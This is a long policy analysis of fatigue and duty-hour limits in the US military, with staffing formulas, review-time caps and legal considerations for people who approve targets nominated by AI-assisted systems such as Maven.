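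Employers need enough staff before a new limit takes effect, as the American controllers' union's warning about overtime suggested, and advance notice alone doesn't guarantee that. IndiGo had known the substance of the new rules for nearly two years. A regulator could require each employer to test its real schedule on paper a few months before the new limit starts, and to hire people or drop work wherever the schedule breaks the limit. The DGCA did something close to this only after the collapse, when it checked IndiGo's captains against a reduced schedule.

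Finally, a limit on hours needs to be paired with a limit on cases. The evidence for pairing them comes mainly from comparing two hospital trials. One held workload constant and found fewer errors on shorter shifts, and the other let workload rise and found more errors on them. No trial has directly compared shorter shifts with and without a constant workload. Employers may also treat a maximum as a target, which the American cytology regulation expressly forbids, so the cap would have to come with enough staff to work below it.

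## Duty limits armed forces already have

Armed forces already limit the working hours of many people whose mistakes can kill. *Military Readiness* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives examples from the American services' regulations. The table gives most of the limits in the report.

| Job | Longest work period | Minimum rest |
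|---|---|---|
| Navy and Air Force aircrew | Varies by service and aircraft | Typically 12 hours before flight duty, with a chance for 8 hours' unbroken sleep |
| Army air traffic controllers | 8-hour shift, 10 hours at most; 40 hours a week, or 50 for up to 60 days | 8 hours before each shift; 24 hours off in every 7 days |
| People who handle, load or maintain weapons or explosives | 12 hours' continuous duty | 8 hours, uninterrupted |
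| Army and Marine Corps drivers | 10 hours' driving in a duty period; longer shifts need specific safeguards | 8 consecutive hours in any 24 |
| Army Corps of Engineers equipment operators | 12 hours in any 24, including time in another job | 8 consecutive hours |
| Navy surface sailors | None listed | A chance for 7.5 hours' sleep in 24, in one block or as 6 hours plus a 1.5-hour nap |

The rules differ in what they count as rest. Aircrew get 12 hours, which include meals and travel, so that they still have time for eight hours' sleep. Drivers get eight hours in total, so one who spends an hour travelling each way and another hour eating and washing has five hours left for sleep. Army controllers also get eight hours, the same gap that civilian controllers on the "rattler" schedule had before a midnight shift.

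Some of the limits would also allow very bad schedules. GAO gives no weekly limit for people who handle weapons. Someone working 12 hours on and eight off could start at 08:00, finish at 20:00 and start again at 04:00. Each shift would begin four hours earlier than the last, and the week would total about 100 hours. Other regulations may prevent this, as the weekly limit does for Army controllers.

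All the limits GAO lists concern hours or sleep. None requires a break from a screen after a set time or caps the number of cases a person may judge.

### Drone crews, missile crews and watch floors

A pilot and a sensor operator operate the MQ-9, an armed American drone, from a ground control station that is often thousands of miles from the aircraft. They watch live video and may have to attack what they see, so their work is closer to target approval than a driver's is. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) lets pilots replace each other during a mission. Each incoming crew member must have a briefing for their own position. The pilot and the sensor operator may not do these briefings at the same time, and the crew changes one position at a time so that somebody is always watching the aircraft. The incoming pilot has the final say on whether it is safe to change over.

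A target approval cell with two reviewers could stagger its shift changes in the same way. One reviewer would then always know the history of the unfinished cases, which would make each handover less disruptive.

The MQ-9 manual supplements the U.S. Air Force's *Flight Operations* (2022), the general flying manual that GAO cites for the 12 hours' rest, so that rule presumably covers drone crews too. The Air Force manual for the RQ-4, an unarmed surveillance drone, has its own sections on crew rest, flight duty periods and managing fatigue.

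Drone crews can probably keep to these rules and still be tired. *Forever Deployed*, a War on the Rocks commentary calling for reform, describes MQ-9 crews who fly combat missions from their home base in the United States. At best they get a break from combat flying every four or five days, and flying plus other duties commonly makes a 12-hour day. That leaves exactly 12 hours for rest, with no margin if a mission runs late. In a GAO survey, an Army drone pilot said extra duties left people in the job "generally sleep deprived always".

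One missile officer, whose job is to wait on alert to launch nuclear weapons, told GAO that he regularly stayed awake for an entire shift of 24 to 36 hours. Another said that colleagues had recently fallen asleep at the console, and that some crews did a poor job of planning their turns to sleep. A third described working a night shift of eight to 12 hours and then continuing until late afternoon. GAO's table covers missile maintenance technicians, who must stop after 12 hours, but it has no entry for crews on alert, who may be on duty two or three times as long. Crews can sleep in turns, which may explain the difference, but this does not protect officers who stay awake for the whole shift.

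A watch floor is a room where staff monitor events around the clock, as in an operations centre. GAO reviewed watch-floor officers because they were likely to suffer from fatigue, and it met with a group of them from the Army. Its table has no entry for them. The closest is a rule that the Army's assault helicopter battalions must put a sleep plan into effect within four hours of occupying a main command post. So the Army has regulated sleep in at least one kind of field headquarters, though GAO does not say how many hours of sleep the plan must provide.

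GAO lists an Air Force limit on the hours of people who load bombs, but its table contains no limit on the hours or caseload of people who approve targets. This is weak evidence that no limit exists for approvers, because GAO listed only examples, and armed forces may classify a rule or leave it to a local commander.

### The Navy after the 2017 collisions

In 2017 the American destroyers USS *Fitzgerald* and USS *John S. McCain* collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. The Navy attributed the accidents partly to overwork and fatigue. It responded in part by moving ships to watch schedules that fit the body clock, so that sailors stand watch and sleep at the same times every day.

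Suppose three teams share one position on the bridge. If each team works five hours and has ten off, the pattern repeats every 15 hours, so a sailor who starts at 08:00 starts again at 23:00, then at 14:00 the next day and at 05:00 the day after. If each team works four hours and has eight off, the pattern repeats every 12 hours, so a sailor who stands watch from 04:00 to 08:00 and from 16:00 to 20:00 does so every day.

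Both schedules average eight hours of watch a day. The first gives longer rest between watches but is worse for sleep, because the rest falls at a different time each day. A rule that required ten hours off between watches would allow the first schedule and forbid the second. For people who work in shifts day and night, a rule therefore has to keep their hours regular as well as set a minimum rest period.

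On the fixed schedule, a sailor can hardly fit 7.5 hours' sleep and a meal into an eight-hour gap. This may be why the Navy's December 2020 policy also accepts six hours' sleep plus a nap.

In May 2021 GAO found that sailors were still not getting enough sleep and that the Navy lacked good information on how tired they were and why. It made four recommendations. By October 2023 the Navy had carried out only one, by ordering its fleets in September 2022 to collect fatigue data from sailors systematically. GAO's *Lack of Sleep Has Left Our Military Less Combat Ready* puts sailors' average sleep on ships at 5.25 hours a day, more than two hours below what the rule is meant to make possible.

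Sailors blamed their poor sleep on short staffing and uncomfortable mattresses, according to *Watchdog* (Ziezulewicz, 2023). Mattresses were the second most common cause of poor sleep in the Navy's 2022 survey, but officials told GAO that nobody in the Navy would pay to replace them across the fleet. The Defense Health Agency also refused because it did not consider mattresses a medical issue. The Navy's rule guarantees a chance to sleep, but a ship can comply on paper while its crew lies awake or catches up on maintenance.

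Seck (2026), in *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds*, reports on a study of survey answers from nearly 16,000 sailors between 2021 and 2024. Exhaustion and stress still appeared to be normal across the Navy and worse on some ships than others. The study did not include aircraft carriers, mainly because of timing and the data available.

The aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* had a collision in 2025 during a deployment to the Middle East. Nobody died, but the Navy's investigation cited fatigue, according to *Towards a Fatigue Management System for the U.S. Navy* by Cordle, a retired Navy captain who has long campaigned for better rules. He points out that a risk briefing had identified fatigue among the ship's senior leaders, who in that condition "would not have been allowed to fly a plane". His comparison is fair in that pilots must rest before they fly. The surface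 fleet's rule gives sailors a chance to sleep, but as GAO summarizes it, nothing in the rule bars a tired officer from the bridge.

### "As mission requirements permit"

The Pentagon also has a general instruction on sleep for everyone in uniform. The services are to build at least seven hours' sleep in every 24 into duty schedules, training plans and even battle plans, "as mission requirements permit". This condition resembles the "staffing and workload permitting" in the American civilian controllers' rules on breaks, but it is broader, because a commander in a war can nearly always find a mission requirement that prevents sleep. The responsibilities that GAO lists include planning naps and recovery time after unavoidable sleep loss, but not recording each exception and the reason for it, as a nuclear plant must when it grants a waiver.

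Few people seem to have been applying the instruction. GAO spoke to health or safety officials in all four services it reviewed, and none knew of the instruction or the duties it gave them. GAO could not find anyone in the services who was responsible for those duties.

GAO also surveyed people in jobs with a high risk of fatigue, including pilots, drone pilots, mechanics, drivers and missile crews. It wrote to 1,720 people in 2023 and received 245 usable replies. Only 6 per cent of enlisted members replied, so GAO's figures cover only the 190 officers. Of these, 26 per cent slept less than six hours a night and 67 per cent slept six to seven. Half rated their sleep as poor, and almost a third said their leaders gave sleep little or no priority. GAO warns that these results cannot be generalised to all officers in such jobs. Tired officers may have been more likely to reply, or less likely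 because they were too busy. But the Pentagon's own, much larger surveys also found short sleep, with most service members reporting six hours or fewer since 2005.

The written answers show how a unit can follow its rules and still have tired people. A Marine Corps fighter pilot wrote that the sleep rules apply to the night before a flight, and that other days are "effectively unregulated". Work piles up while pilots follow the rest rules for flying, so they clear it on other days in what the pilot called "planned periods of sleep deprivation". The rest rule protects the flight without reducing the pilot's work, much as shorter shifts for hospital residents left fewer doctors to care for the same number of patients.

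A limit that covered only the hours a headquarters officer spends on target approval could likewise push planning, reports and meetings into the hours meant for sleep. The Army Corps of Engineers avoids part of this problem by counting the hours its equipment operators work in other jobs.

When the rules do not provide enough rest, aviation units can also use stimulants. According to the Congressional Research Service, a flight surgeon may prescribe them to aircrew if the unit commander authorizes it. All the services allow dextroamphetamine, and the Air Force also allows modafinil. Taking them is voluntary, and under the regulations schedules and rest remain the main protection. Civilian rules do not let commercial pilots use stimulants. The services therefore accept that rest will not be enough for some missions, but they require both a doctor and a commander to be involved when that happens.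 The general instruction requires neither a signature nor a medical opinion before a unit goes without sleep.

### Seven of nine recommendations

By August 2026, GAO had marked seven of the nine recommendations in its 2024 report as implemented. The Pentagon set up a working group on fatigue in December 2024 and formally put it in charge of the subject in February 2026, as an adviser to the department's top health official. Each service has named an office responsible for the instruction's sleep provisions. Under the two open recommendations, the Pentagon would list all its research on fatigue and use the list to reduce duplication. GAO had counted nearly 130 such projects in seven years.

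These steps settle who is responsible for fatigue, which nobody could tell GAO in 2024. They do not show that anyone sleeps more, because none of the nine recommendations asked the services to check whether units keep to their hours. A 2021 Pentagon study had called for duty schedules that ensure eight hours' sleep. In one recommendation, GAO asked the Pentagon either to set a timetable for carrying out the study's proposals or to explain why it would not. GAO closed that recommendation after the working group wrote a paper on what the department had done. A unit's schedule could still allow only five hours' sleep.

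In June 2026 the working group held the military's first summit on sleep and fatigue, with more than 130 experts. Cordle welcomed it, but wrote that the Navy still had no programme combining policy, research and education. He published a draft instruction to create one, which the Navy had not adopted. He and the Navy's sleep specialists had spent more than a year writing it. The draft lets individual commands choose their watch schedules. It is mainly for ships, but extends its basic principles to "staffs, guard forces and watch floors", which would probably include people who approve targets at a naval headquarters.

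## How many reviewers a limit would require

Any rule that limits reviewers' time at the screen, or the number of cases each may judge, means an armed force needs more reviewers to clear the same number of nominations. How many more depends mainly on how many nominations arrive each day and how long each takes to review. Officials often quote daily volumes but seldom say how long reviewers spend on each target.

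### What the daily figures count

American officers are planning for 1,500 targets a day in a large war in Europe. In February 2026 Brigadier General Steven Carpenter told reporters that the Army must be able to "develop, maintain custody, and pass" at least that many in 24 hours, according to Army Times. Maintaining custody means tracking a target continuously so that nobody loses or misidentifies it as data move between headquarters. Because the figure covers targets found, tracked and passed on, it is closer to a count of nominations than of strikes.

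Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Staff identify targets before they vet them, so some of the 3,000, possibly many, would never reach an approver. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which works on modernizing the alliance's forces, for example, wants a system that can reduce 10,000 potential targets to 1,000 priority engagements.

GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) reports that a targeting team from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in support of an operation. Officials there believed that advanced AI tools could raise the number to 5,000 a day in the future.

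Later accounts use the figure of 5,000 targets a day to describe current operations, but two that draw on the journalist Katrina Manson's work on Maven differ on what it counts. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* says American forces went from hitting under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 once large language models were added. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives 1,000 and 5,000 as the number the system could process. Processing is the likelier meaning, because the war against Iran opened at a much lower rate. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the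 military had by then claimed to have hit more than 12,000 targets. The heavy bombing lasted about five weeks, so the average was at least 340 a day, roughly a third of the opening rate.

The Army also has a goal that counts decisions. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes it as 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, and a decision to dismiss a target counts as much as a decision to choose one. For a war with China, the retired general David Deptula suggests thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

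Staffing depends on how many nominations reach a reviewer, which none of these figures measures exactly. Counts of strikes omit the nominations that reviewers rejected, while counts of potential targets include many that analysts or software discard before review.

### Twenty seconds, or 45 days

The best-known review time, about 20 seconds per target, comes from an April 2024 article in the Israeli magazine +972. The article quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, a system that they said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending that long on each target, mostly to check that the person was male, and reviewing dozens a day. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently. According to Air & Space Forces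 Magazine, it has also said that human analysts make the final decision. It did not say in either statement how long the analysts take.

If the officer's account is accurate, the caseload does not explain the haste. Even a hundred targets at 20 seconds each would take only 33 minutes.

Other published times include more than the review itself. Deptula says planners told him in 2015 that approval of a target in Syria could take over 45 days, because the rules for some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Most of that time was presumably spent waiting. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said in a speech that during an exercise one targeting cell had cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes (reported by Breaking Defense). Approval would have taken only part of those minutes.

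### The staffing formula

With so little to go on, the review time has to be an assumption. Suppose a cell works around the clock, and each reviewer works an eight-hour shift with 30 minutes off after every 90 minutes at the screen. That leaves six hours, or 360 minutes, at the position. The number of reviewers needed each day is:

R = N × m / T

The number of reviewers required, R, is Nm / T, where N is the number of nominations, m the minutes each one takes and T the minutes a reviewer spends at the position per shift. If T is 360, then 1,500 nominations at five minutes each require 7,500 / 360, or 21 reviewers after rounding up. At 30 minutes each, they require 125.

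At 20 seconds the formula gives two reviewers, which is too few to cover 24 hours. Two people on eight-hour shifts leave the screen unattended for at least a third of the day, and keeping one person there throughout takes four.

The matching case cap is T divided by m, or 72 nominations a shift at five minutes each and 12 at half an hour. Like the cap on cervical smears, it guarantees only the average time per case.

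| Daily volume | What it counts | Reviewers at 5 minutes | Reviewers at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Processed by one corps's team | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | Struck in Iran on the first day | 14 | 84 |
| 1,500 | Developed, tracked and passed on (US Army plan) | 21 | 125 |
| 3,000 | Identified (a European general's wish) | 42 | 250 |
| 5,000 | Processed (a hope for future AI tools) | 70 | 417 |
| 24,000 | Decisions, at 1,000 an hour all day | 334 | 2,000 |

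At the press briefing with Carpenter, Colonel Jeffrey Pickler said that processing 1,500 targets a day was "beyond the human scope" and that the answer was AI and automation. He is probably right about finding targets. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Approving targets takes much less work, since 125 reviewers could give each of the 1,500 targets half an hour.

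Finding 125 qualified people is harder than paying for them. NATO's targeting staff need formal training and accreditation, and JAPCC lists their small number among the reasons the alliance struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011. The formula gives only three reviewers for 30 targets at half an hour each, so the difficulty in Libya must have come largely from work that the formula leaves out. JAPCC also blames slow data systems and legal and policy friction among the allies, which could still slow a force that hired all the reviewers in the table.

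### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System in exercises, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of what the software has achieved.

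The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the 2,000 probably included many people who never judged a target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in 2026 that before such software, staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If those figures were exact, software that did all the gathering could cut 2,000 people to 60 without reducing the time spent on judgement. Going from 60 to 20 would require faster judgement, unless the 2,000 and the 20 were doing different jobs. Cukor's percentages were surely rough, so the calculation shows only that most of the reduction in staff could have come from automating clerical work.

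The time available to review each target depends on how many targets the force chooses to process. Twenty people working the shifts described above have a combined 7,200 minutes at the screen per day. If they did nothing but review, they would have 131 minutes per target at 55 targets a day, just under five minutes at 1,500, and 86 seconds at 5,000. JAPCC's article, by a retired British air vice-marshal who advises the software company Oracle, calls for more than ten times the capacity with no increase in staff. Review could remain careful under that plan only if the staff now spend at least nine-tenths of their time on work that software can take over.

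### A second reviewer, days off and a surge

The 21 reviewers in the basic example work seven days a week, and only one of them checks each nomination. Adding a second, independent reviewer doubles the work. Giving reviewers two days off a week multiplies the number needed by 7/5. The last column of the table keeps the days off and also doubles the volume to 3,000 nominations a day.

| Time per review | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Two reviewers, with days off | The same, at 3,000 a day |
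|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 21 | 42 | 59 | 117 |
| 30 minutes | 125 | 250 | 350 | 700 |

The top row again leaves out the need to keep somebody at the screen all night. Leave, illness and training would require still more reviewers. If they took a tenth of everyone's time, the number needed would rise from 59 to 65.

A force is unlikely to keep 117 reviewers for a surge that may never come. Suppose it keeps 59 and the volume doubles. If the reviewers keep their days off, each review gets two and a half minutes instead of five. If the commander cancels all days off, each review gets about three and a half minutes, but the reviewers begin to lose the rest that makes up for a week of short sleep. To keep five minutes per review, the cell would have to drop the second reviewer, borrow trained staff or send fewer nominations forward. A limit should specify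 in advance which of these options a commander may use.

Even the 350 reviewers in the bottom row, who would give every nomination two separate half-hour reviews, are less than a fifth of the staff behind the 2003 cell.

### Targets vetted before a war

Vetting targets in peacetime lets reviewers do much of the work without time pressure. Suppose a force builds a bank of 10,000 targets and spends half an hour reviewing each. That takes about 833 shifts, so 25 reviewers could finish in 34 working days. On the day of an attack, a reviewer would need only to check that nothing had changed. At five minutes each, 1,500 checks would need 21 people instead of 125.

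The first day of strikes on Iran relied on this kind of preparation. Tollast and colleagues say the attackers could strike on that scale only because they had brought together decades of data. The number of strikes that day is therefore weak evidence of how many targets anyone reviewed that day.

A target bank can also run out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a *Washington Post* investigation found that Israel's army exhausted a list of Hamas targets compiled over years, then used AI tools to generate more to keep up the pace of strikes. Once the bank is empty, the longer review time applies again, and a cell staffed for five-minute checks would be short about 100 reviewers.

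### Tiers by expected civilian harm

A cell can also spend less time on nominations where less is at stake. In a hypothetical mix of 1,500 nominations, 1,050 have no civilians nearby and get two minutes each, 375 have a few and get ten minutes, and 75 have many and get an hour. The total is 10,350 minutes, which would require 29 reviewers. Giving every nomination an hour would require 250 reviewers.

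Deptula gives a reason to expect a large bottom tier in a war between major powers. He argues that a senior Chinese missile commander would be in a deep bunker, with no civilians around him. An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that such a war would still endanger civilians, partly because China could jam or deceive weapons so that they hit something else. Reviewing each target for longer would not prevent those misdirected strikes.

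The tiers depend on the civilian estimate being right. If the file omits a family living in the building, the nomination goes to the two-minute tier, where the reviewer is least likely to notice the error. A cell could guard against this by giving the ten-minute review to a random one in twenty bottom-tier nominations, which would add one reviewer to the 29.

Commanders can also move the boundary between tiers. If the cell reclassified the 75 hardest nominations into the middle tier, the number of reviewers would fall from 29 to 19, although the buildings and families involved would be the same. A cell short of staff would have a strong incentive to do this, and thresholds do move in war. Israel's army reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept per senior Hamas operative from one to 15. If a limit relies on tiers, someone who does not have to staff the cell should therefore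 define them.

### Returning weak nominations early

Some nominations arrive without a recent image or a second source. If a clerk or software spends one minute checking each of the 1,500 files and returns 450 incomplete ones, half-hour reviews need 92 people instead of 125, counting the screening time. With five-minute reviews, the number falls only from 21 to 19.

Analysts will correct and resubmit some of the returned files. If they resubmitted all 450 the same day, the cell would need about 130 people, compared with 163 if it read every weak file in full twice. The check should cover only whether the file is complete, because a clerk who also judged whether the target was sound would be reviewing it with one minute per case.

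### Stale files and moving targets

Target files go out of date while they wait for review. The American no-strike list can also be old, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Palantir has demonstrated a check that searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a set distance of a target, and it can add newer sources such as phone locations and social media. The user chooses the distance, the data and how often to run the check, so a hurried targeting cell could choose settings that make it nearly worthless.

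If 40% of the 1,500 nominations waited long enough to need a second five-minute review, the number of reviewers would rise from 21 to 30. The harm from skipping that review is hard to estimate, because armed forces publish little about which check failed after a mistake. Tollast and colleagues note that human error has been blamed for strikes on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed over 150 civilians, most of them children. They do not identify the error.

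Reviewers need fresh evidence more often for moving targets than for fixed ones. Satellite images can arrive too late to locate a moving vehicle, so staff in Ukraine have relied heavily on intercepted signals. Confirming those signals visually requires a drone or another sensor that several headquarters may want at once. A reviewer can take up another case while waiting, but has to reread the first one when the image arrives. If each of the four spells at the screen also began with ten minutes of catching up, each shift would have 320 useful minutes instead of 360, and the basic example would need 24 reviewers instead of 21.

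The formula also assumes that nominations arrive evenly, which nominations of moving targets do not. Seven reviewers on each of three shifts, with a quarter of them on a break at any time, can clear 63 nominations an hour at five minutes each. That is just enough for an even flow of 1,500 a day, or 62.5 an hour. If 500 of the 1,500 arrive within four hours because the enemy has begun an advance, the reviewers face 125 an hour and end the four hours with 248 cases waiting. Clearing those cases would take another 19 hours as the rest of the day's nominations came in, and many of the targets would have moved by then. To keep up at five minutes each, the shift would need 14 people. With seven, they would have two and a half minutes per target.

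## Whether such limits could be imposed on target approval

If seven reviewers receive twice their usual number of target nominations, they can keep up by spending half as long on each. A rule to prevent that would need several parts, and commanders, ministries, legislatures and treaty conferences could each write some of them.

### A rule in five parts

The figures in this table are examples, not recommendations.

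| Part | Example | Who could best impose it | What the software must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case cap | 72 decisions per reviewer per shift | Ministry, with commanders free to go lower | Every decision, who made it and when |
| Minimum review time | Two minutes before anyone can approve | Ministry or legislature | When the reviewer opened the file, and which parts |
| Compulsory breaks | 30 minutes after 90 at the screen | Commander | Time at the screen, and who took over |
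| Order of cases | Shuffled within priority bands | Commander | The order drawn, and every change to it |
| Waiver | One reviewer, one shift | Ministry or legislature | Who signed, why, and how many extra cases followed |

The cap should count every decision, including rejections and returned files. If it counted only approvals, a reviewer could rush the rejections, and one who had reached the cap could keep working but would have to reject even sound nominations. The ministry should set the cap, because a commander who needs targets has a reason to set it high.

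To enforce a minimum review time, the software would disable the approve button until the time had passed. The button for returning a file should stay enabled, so that a reviewer who sees that the only photograph is six years old can send the file back immediately. The clock has to start when the reviewer opens the file, and it should run on one file at a time. Otherwise a reviewer could open 20 files, wait two minutes and approve them all.

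The software could also lock the screen after 90 minutes, provided a colleague has taken over the queue. It cannot detect whether the reviewer then rests or writes a report on another computer, so a supervisor would have to check. The commander should define the priority bands, because they change with the operation. But someone who is not waiting for the target to be approved should sign waivers, and each waiver should cover one person for one shift, for the reasons that the American nuclear plants and the Indian airline illustrate.

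### Who could write the rule

A commander's directive can take effect the same day, and the commander can withdraw it just as quickly. Rules of engagement carry more weight, because a soldier who breaks them risks punishment. But they mainly address the people who fire, and a pilot cannot know how long a reviewer spent on a target unless the software attaches the review record to the target. British forces could also put limits in a Targeting and Effects Directive, which defines what forces may target and who may take which decisions, according to a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) paper by Tollast and colleagues.

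Ministry policy covers every command and outlasts any one commander, but the ministry can rewrite it under pressure, as the FAA did with its rule on controllers' rest before midnight shifts. A statute is harder to undo, but it is public. If it required a ten-minute review of every mobile target, an enemy could move its launchers every nine minutes. A legislature could avoid this by requiring the ministry to set limits, keep the figures secret and report breaches to a committee.

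A treaty would bind opponents too, at least on paper. Nobody could check their compliance, because the review logs would sit inside secret headquarters.

### The five-second floor

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum review time of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. Its argument starts from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying what counts as judgement. An operator who glances at a recommendation and approves it may therefore comply.

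The five-second figure comes from two bodies of research. Drivers who take back control from an automated car need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the road. Their understanding improves up to about seven seconds and then levels off. The upper bound comes from studies of telling friend from foe in combat, where position updates about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse.

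Neither finding fits target approval well. A driver has to take in a scene visible through the windscreen, while a reviewer has to judge whether the information in a file is true. The ten-second result concerns stale data. If the display keeps updating during a ten-second review, the positions do not become ten seconds old, so the research supports keeping data fresh rather than keeping reviews short.

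The article opens with an imaginary naval intelligence officer whose console shows an attack craft with 94 per cent confidence. She has time to read the number but not to ask what the other 6 per cent contains, or whether the intercepted signal came from the vessel in the picture. Five seconds would hardly be enough for those questions. The article also cites the Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The battery's operator had less than ten seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that the case does not prove a five-second minimum would have prevented the shooting.

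The proposal excludes systems that destroy incoming rockets, missiles and shells, because they have no time to wait. Commanders could waive the minimum review time for operational need. They could also require longer reviews where many civilians live nearby, where a decision is hard to reverse or where the type of target is ambiguous.

A minimum of five seconds per target would still let a reviewer approve 720 targets an hour. The US Army plans for 1,500 targets a day, which one person could approve in two hours and five minutes. The 20 seconds per target that an Israeli officer described to +972 is four times that minimum.

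Even the figure of 720 holds only if the minimum times for different cases do not overlap. The proposal measures the time from the machine's recommendation to the attack, so if 50 recommendations arrive together, the minimum time for all 50 ends at once. A recommendation that has waited an hour in a queue has already met the minimum before anyone opens it.

A five-second minimum is defensible for an operator watching a single radar track, whose task is somewhat like the driver's. For a nomination file, it could at most prevent instant approval, and only if the clock started when the reviewer opened the file.

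### Congress and the weapons convention

Members of the US Congress have so far asked for information about one disastrous strike, on a school in Minab, Iran. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026 would make the Pentagon give the committee its final report on the strike within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release. Neither clause would limit the pace of attacks.

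Diplomats have discussed limits on attacks, but for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a person approving each strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which was adopted in 1980 and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have debated these lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

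*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the convention's group of governmental experts, includes something close to a case cap. One clause calls for limits or other restrictions on the scale of an operation, including its duration, its area and "the number of engagements" that the weapons can undertake autonomously, but sets no figure.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the report contained elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they had not agreed whether the instrument should be binding. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and that the work should not lead to a binding instrument.

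Campaigners wanted the convention's review conference in November to start negotiating a binding protocol within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement that left a binding treaty possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. On that timetable, a binding limit from this convention is unlikely before the end of 2028.

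A treaty cap on autonomous attacks would probably not cover a target approval cell, because a system whose every attack a person approves falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A state could therefore avoid the cap by having someone approve each attack in a second. To prevent this, the treaty would need to define human approval and require enough time to look at the evidence.

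### What "feasible" requires

Existing law sets no maximum hours or caseload for approving targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, does require those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a lawful military one. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be customary law also, which would bind them anyway.

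Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. One disadvantage he mentions is that longer reviews would let the same number of operators process fewer targets. A state may therefore decline a precaution if the military disadvantage is too great, but it could never use that disadvantage to excuse deliberately attacking civilians.

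Wolf lists working hours, fatigue and the time available among the factors that affect how well a human check works, so limits on them are possible precautions. Whether a state has to adopt them depends partly on how often its software is wrong. Wolf contrasts a system that wrongly marks two targets in ten with one that wrongly marks one in a hundred. Suppose each sends a cell 1,500 nominations a day, and that tired reviewers miss 20 per cent of the wrong ones while rested reviewers miss 10 per cent. Rest would then prevent 30 wrong approvals a day with the worse system and one or two with the better one, for the same number of extra staff.

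A state that has not measured its software's error rate cannot make this comparison, and Wolf puts measuring it first among the possible precautions at this stage. At some point, cost also stops being an excuse. Wolf writes that using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if its error rate is extremely high and the reviewers do not correct the errors.

A check by tired or hurried reviewers can sometimes satisfy Article 57. A unit under fire with two officers still awake may have no better option. But a headquarters that had months to plan and enough trained people for three shifts would struggle to explain why one shift worked for 16 hours, or why reviewers spent 20 seconds on a building they could have examined weeks earlier. This follows from Wolf's test, but no court has to accept it.

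The commander would share responsibility with the reviewer. A committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's war crimes tribunal stated that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets. The commander controls reviewers' schedules, and a system whose reviewers cannot stay alert is hard to call effective.

### Targets that move

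Delay costs most when the target will soon be gone. If a target is equally likely to leave in any minute, the share that has left after a delay d is:

L = 1 − e^(−d/τ)

Here τ is the average time that a target of this kind stays where it is. The stays in the table are invented.

| Average stay | Lost to a 5-second delay | Lost to a 5-minute delay | Lost to a 30-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.4% | 22% | 78% |
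| 1 hour | 0.1% | 8% | 39% |
| 3 days | Under 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

A half-hour minimum for review would make most attacks on mobile rocket launchers impossible, and a launcher that escapes may fire on a town. The objection that delay can also kill civilians is therefore sound for these targets. They need a short minimum, priority in the queue and, in extreme cases, a waiver.

The objection that checks delay strikes is much weaker for targets that stay put. A half-hour check makes almost no difference when a field headquarters remains in place for three days, and even less when a building has stood for ten years. A force may need to hit hundreds of such sites on the same night to achieve surprise, but it can check them beforehand.

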